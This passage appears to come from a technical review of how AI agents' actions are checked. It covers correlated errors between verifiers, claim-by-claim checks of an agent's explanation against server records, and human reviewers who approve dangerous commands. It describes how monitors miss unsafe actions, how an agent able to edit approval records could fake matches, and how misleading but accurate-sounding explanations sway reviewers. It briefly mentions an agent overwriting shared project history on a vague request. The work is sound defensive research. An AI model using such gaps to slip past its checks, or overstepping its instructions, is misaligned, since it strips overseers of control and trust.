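The table adds an invented false-positive rate of 5% for each verifier and assumes that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

| Correlation | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 56% | 5% |

If their errors are independent, the two verifiers together catch 69% of unsafe outputs but block 9.8% of safe ones, almost twice as many as a single verifier would. An operator could instead use one verifier and lower its threshold until it also blocked 9.8% of safe outputs. It would then catch about 58% of unsafe outputs, assuming its scores for safe and unsafe outputs followed bell curves of equal width. The second verifier would therefore be worth having, though it might not be if the two verifiers' errors were highly correlated.

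The operator should also be careful about mentioning the other verifier in the prompt, since the blocking rate in Sidot's study did not change when the agent was told it was one of several controls.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a set covering 71 models, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. Using two of the best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

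Other studies have found similar agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak support for letting any single verifier block an output, because that rule would also block every safe output that even one of the 15 misjudged.

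These results only partly apply to verifiers. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has just one wrong answer, so two verifiers that are both wrong always agree. The important measure is how often they are wrong about the same outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this in its baseline, as the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. For two verifiers that each miss 56% of unsafe outputs, that probability is 39% if their errors are independent and 100% if they miss the same outputs.

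*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlations between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, they ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. If two verifiers' misses were correlated that strongly, the pair in the example would miss about 50% of unsafe outputs, barely better than one verifier alone. Forecasting probably overstates the correlation between verifiers, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Still, the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

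Combining different kinds of verifier may help more than combining different language models. When Cunningham and colleagues scored attempts to extract information about weapons, their probe and a separate guard ranked the attempts less similarly than two separate guards did. Combining the probe with a guard reduced successful attacks more than combining the two guards. They chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which slightly favours every combination, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and guard. Their tests don't show whether a guard with reasoning and one without would complement each other as well.

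One experiment measured how often people and an AI verifier miss the same dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. It then ran Claude Code's verifier on the same commands.

| | Verifier blocked | Verifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

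If the verifier and the testers had made independent errors, about 100 commands would have gotten past both, close to the actual 110. Their errors did overlap somewhat, since the testers blocked 15% of the commands that the verifier caught and only 5% of those it missed. But the correlation was only about 0.09, far lower than in the forecasting study.

The testers would nevertheless have added very little as a second verifier. If either could block a command, recall would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. They also became less careful, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have had less reason to be careful than a developer would, since they weren't working on their own code, although Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. A person who saw only the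 commands a verifier had flagged would have far fewer to read and might examine them more closely, but this experiment did not test that.

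## Checking the explanation against evidence

Anyone with access to the right records can check whether an explanation is correct, even without knowing whether it is faithful. But many explanations mix facts with opinions. If a verifier writes "The deletion looks routine and the operations team approved it", a record could confirm the approval, but no record covers whether the deletion looks routine.

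An explanation is easier to check if its writer has to break it into fixed types of claims, such as who asked for the action, what it will change and which policy permits it. Software can then compare each claim with the relevant record. This works only if the writer cannot alter the records, since an agent that could edit the list of approvals could make any claim of approval match it.

### One payment, claim by claim

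*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a check of this kind for agents that use software tools. Before each action, the agent fills in a form with the action's purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the policy that applies, the risk level and any untrusted material in its input. The system treats everything on the form as unproven. It doesn't request the model's reasoning, and the form's free-text summary doesn't affect the decision.

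Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay a printing firm's invoice, up to $500. The server stores the request as a record containing the permitted operation, the $500 limit and the firm's registered account. It takes the clerk's identity from the login, not from the form. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment, which has to satisfy

$$\text{amount proposed} \le \text{limit on the form} \le \text{limit in the request}.$$

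The account also has to match in all three places. The table applies Zhu and Wang's rules to invented versions of the payment.

| Payment proposed | What the agent puts on the form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $480 to the registered account | Up to $500 to that account, with the invoice and current policy listed | Review by a person |
| $480 to a new account given in the invoice | Up to $500 to the new account | Deny: the request has a different account |
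| $4,800 to the registered account | Up to $500 | Deny: the payment exceeds the form |
| $480 to the registered account | Up to $5,000 | Deny: the form exceeds the request |
| $480 to the registered account | No mention of the invoice | Deny: the server has a record of the invoice |
| $480 to the registered account | An outdated version of the payment policy | Deny: the policy has changed |

A person reviews even the correct payment, because Zhu and Wang classify payments as high-risk and the system sends every high-risk action for review. The payment also goes to review if the server can't retrieve one of the records, since a missing record never counts as a match.

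The software needs the original request to detect problems such as the payment to the new account. The form describes that payment accurately, so a check that compared only the form and the payment would find nothing wrong.

In the last three rows, the clerk wanted exactly the payment that the agent proposed, and only the form was wrong. An agent that fills in forms carelessly will therefore cause false alarms even when its actions are safe.

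### What the rules guarantee and what the tests covered

The possible results run from "allow" through "review" to "deny". The system combines the result for the form with the agent's ordinary permissions and with any other controls on the action, and the strictest result wins:

$$d = \max(d_{\text{permissions}},\ d_{\text{form}},\ d_{\text{controls}}).$$

An explanation, however persuasive, can therefore never give an agent permission it lacks. It can only leave the decision unchanged or make it stricter, so adding the check can't lower recall or the false-positive rate.

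Zhu and Wang also prove that an action never goes ahead if it contradicts one of the critical records, provided that every action passes through the check, the comparisons work correctly, and the records are accurate and current. If the server has the wrong account on file, for example, the system will enforce the wrong account. The proof also requires the system to repeat the check just before the action, even if a person has approved it, because the clerk might withdraw the request while the payment waits for review.

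The tests were much narrower. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios based on eight tasks. In 96 of the scenarios, the action or the form contradicted a critical record. They compared the full check with three weaker ones.

| What the system requires | Contradictory cases allowed |
|---|---|
| Any written reason | 60 of 96 |
| A properly completed form | 55 of 96 |
| A form that matches the proposed action | 35 of 96 |
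| A form and action that match the server's records | 0 of 96 |

Requiring a written reason did not by itself stop any cases. All 36 cases that this version held back involved high-risk tools, and such cases go to review regardless of what the agent writes.

The zero in the last row shows only that the program follows its own rules, because the researchers used those rules to decide the right answer for each case. The full check handled all eight scenarios that combined a sound action with a correct form as intended, but eight is too few to estimate how often it would delay legitimate work.

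Another test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. The full check denied all 12 attacks, while the weaker versions held all 12 for human review. The improvement matters only if a reviewer would have approved some of them, which is plausible because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Zhu and Wang also had four models fill in the forms and supplied the relevant facts in the prompt. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B led to the right decision on all 24 of their first attempts, but the software couldn't read 17 of the 24 from Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. Telling the models what was wrong did not help overall. Of the replies that arrived, 81% led to the right decision before this feedback and 79% after it. None of the 64 attempts that called for denial ended in "allow".

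None of the tests carried out a real action or repeated the check after a person's approval. Both researchers work at Accentrust, which maintains the software framework the check is meant to work with. They have not released their code or data.

### A phishing filter that checks its explanations

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check in a filter for phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The filter scores each email using fixed rules and its similarity to known phishing emails, and the score determines the verdict. A language model then writes a few sentences of explanation, each tagged with the type of claim it makes.

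A checker compares the explanation with the evidence the filter stored. A similarity figure must match a stored figure within 0.01, and a quoted phrase must appear in the email. Claims about the sender or the links must agree with the filter's findings. The explanation may name a type of attack only if the email met every condition for it.

Hakim and colleagues tested the checker on 30 plausible but wrong explanations and 9 faithful ones. It accepted none of the wrong ones and all of the faithful ones. An earlier checker, which looked for keywords, accepted all five wrong explanations that invented claims about similarity but none of the other 25. The new checker therefore did better on wrong explanations only in those five cases, where the claim could be refuted by a stored number or the absence of one. Because the test included only 30 wrong explanations, the true rate of wrongly accepted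 explanations could be as high as about 12%, even if those 30 were typical.

The filter reaches its verdict before the check, so the check improves the record but not the detection. The record can still help people improve the filter later. For example, according to one explanation, the filter's rules had spotted the word "urgent". The checker rejected this because the rule for urgent language applies only to the body of an email, and the word was in the subject line. The rejection showed that the filter misses urgent language in subject lines.

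One of the researchers also labelled 260 sentences from real explanations of 60 emails, and marked 28.8% as contradicted by the evidence. Of these 260 sentences, 213 only restated an entry in the stored evidence. The researcher marked 60 of the 213 as contradicted, but a mechanical comparison found that 212 were true. Using the mechanical results for these sentences lowers the overall share contradicted to 6.2%.

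The researchers made this correction after seeing the labels, and they had only one annotator. Still, the result suggests that people can be unreliable at a comparison that software does easily. The other 47 sentences required judgment, and the annotator found only 61.7% of them supported. Most of the errors concerned whether an email was urgent or what type of attack it was.

### Storing verification status as data

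Suppose the payment to the printing firm needs the finance manager's approval, and an agent writes, "Approved by the finance manager (not yet confirmed)." Another agent may drop the words in brackets when it shortens the note, which would affect approvals in the way Hu measured. The system could instead follow Hu's advice and store the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim.

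| Field | Invented example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The finance manager approved this | Agent |
| Action | Pay $480 to the printing firm | Server |
| Source | An email, with its digest | Server |
| Status | Unverified | Server |

Agents can then reword the claim while the software copies the status unchanged. A fixed rule can hold any payment whose status is not "verified", without relying on a model to notice the caveat. The field also protects against false labels, because an agent that writes "verified" in its note doesn't change the status stored on the server. Showing the status to a model is not enough, since several of Hu's verifiers approved risky actions despite an "unverified" label.

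A digest is a short code computed from a document's contents. Changing the document changes the code, so a digest can show that a claim refers to the same version of an email as the one on the server. It can't show that the email is true, because a forged approval also has a valid digest.

Zhu and Wang handle outside material in much this way. The agent must give the source's type and digest, and the server compares both with its own record. The agent can also state whether the material influenced it, but this statement doesn't affect the decision because the system can't verify it. In their scenarios, leaving out a source or giving an old digest led to denial. They did not pass the records through a chain of agents like the one in Hu's experiment, so whether the status would survive in practice is untested.

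Their audit record also lacks fields for the user, session and action it belongs to. An approval needs these fields because the finance manager's genuine approval of yesterday's payment shouldn't authorise a different payment today.

In *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan suggest labelling individual claims in explanations shown to people. Software would look up every figure and citation and mark each one as verified or unverifiable. The system could then block explanations that contain unverifiable claims. They did not test this either.

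### Judgments that no record can settle

Before the server can enforce the clerk's request, a person or program has to turn it into a record. "Pay the printers, up to $500" is hard to misread. "Settle up with the printers" gives no limit and leaves unclear whether to pay an invoice that the firm and the clerk are disputing. If a model records a limit of $5,000, the check will enforce that limit. Zhu and Wang's guarantees don't cover mistakes at this step.

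The user who told Claude Code to "clean up the PR" left a similar gap, because no record showed whether that included overwriting the project's shared history. A check can detect the missing record and trigger a question to the user, but it can't determine what the user meant. Even when all the records are in order, it can't determine whether an action is wise, such as paying on time for work that turned out badly.

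An explanation can also cite accurate details and still mislead. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write explanations of scam messages that cited the suspicious details but presented them as harmless. One message claimed the reader's bank account had been suspended and demanded an immediate update. The explanation mentioned both details and described them as routine fraud prevention. A checker that only confirmed the details appeared in the message would have accepted the explanation.

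An and colleagues collected 252 ratings of such explanations from 28 people, covering 18 messages. On a five-point scale, misleading explanations that used the scam detector's evidence scored 3.66 for how well they referred to the message, but only 3.00 for helpfulness. Explanations that interpreted the evidence correctly generally scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for helpfulness, so people partly noticed the problem. The misleading explanations did refer to the message, so the 3.66 isn't really a mistake, but an explanation can cite a message accurately and still mislead.

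Another language model may be able to catch this kind of distortion. GPT-5.4 gave the misleading explanations a helpfulness score of 1.00, compared with 4.89 for the correct ones. But it was rating how well each explanation helped the user understand why the message was risky, so the rating question already identified the message as risky, whereas a verifier has to determine that itself.

### Effects on human reviewers

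An explanation may improve people's decisions when it is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both effects using GPT-3.5. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged whether 20 claims from a collection designed to fool people were true or false. One group saw only the claims, one also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and one saw the model's answer with its explanation.

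| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations improved accuracy about as much as the passages did, and people took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.53 with passages. But when the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help at all. Overall, people who read the explanations did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer from the model, which was right 78% of the time.

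If the accuracies in the last two columns stayed the same, such explanations would beat passages only when the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Newer models would probably exceed 70% on these claims. Checking for unsafe actions is harder for a reviewer, because an attacker can look for cases in which the verifier is wrong.

Si and colleagues tested two ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong explanations. One group saw an argument that the claim was true next to an argument that it was false, and another saw both the passages and the explanation. Both methods reduced that reliance, but neither made people more accurate overall than showing them the passages alone.

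Fan and colleagues studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. They showed each of 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, along with an AI system's answer and explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

In about 65% of cases, people gave the explanation as their reason. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When people relied on what they already knew, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

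The near-equal ratings come from people who relied on the explanation. That group probably excludes many who recognised a mistake, since they are likely to give prior knowledge as their reason. Across all the reasons people gave, they trusted right answers to easy questions more (4.98 on average) than wrong ones (3.69). On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

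The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations raised trust. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, and they measured trust ratings rather than decisions to approve answers.

The most persuasive explanations tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals worked less well. This is still a concern because verifiers usually write in that neutral, expert style whether they are right or wrong, so a reviewer can't judge an explanation by its style.

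### Explanations for audit and appeal

An explanation can be useful for an audit or an appeal even if it isn't persuasive, because people can use it to decide what to look up. If the system blocks the clerk's payment and reports that the account differs from the one in the request, the clerk can check the account with the firm and either correct the request or report fraud.

Zhu and Wang's system gives a specific reason of this kind for every denial. This detail could help an attacker adjust the next attempt, so they recommend giving the agent a vaguer reason than the auditor receives.

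The system stores the claims, the comparison results and the digests so that auditors can rerun the rules later. To protect private information, it does not store the text of emails and documents. An auditor who wants to know what the invoice contained needs separate access to it, and the company must have kept a copy. Si and colleagues' results are a reason to provide that access, since people coped better with the model's mistakes when they read the sources instead of its explanation.

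Marking an explanation as checked could also make reviewers too confident in it, especially if the underlying records are wrong. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this risk but did not test their system with human reviewers. They recommend prominently showing reviewers the limits on the action and any failed comparisons. They also recommend measuring how often reviewers approve unsafe actions instead of how much reviewers trust the system.
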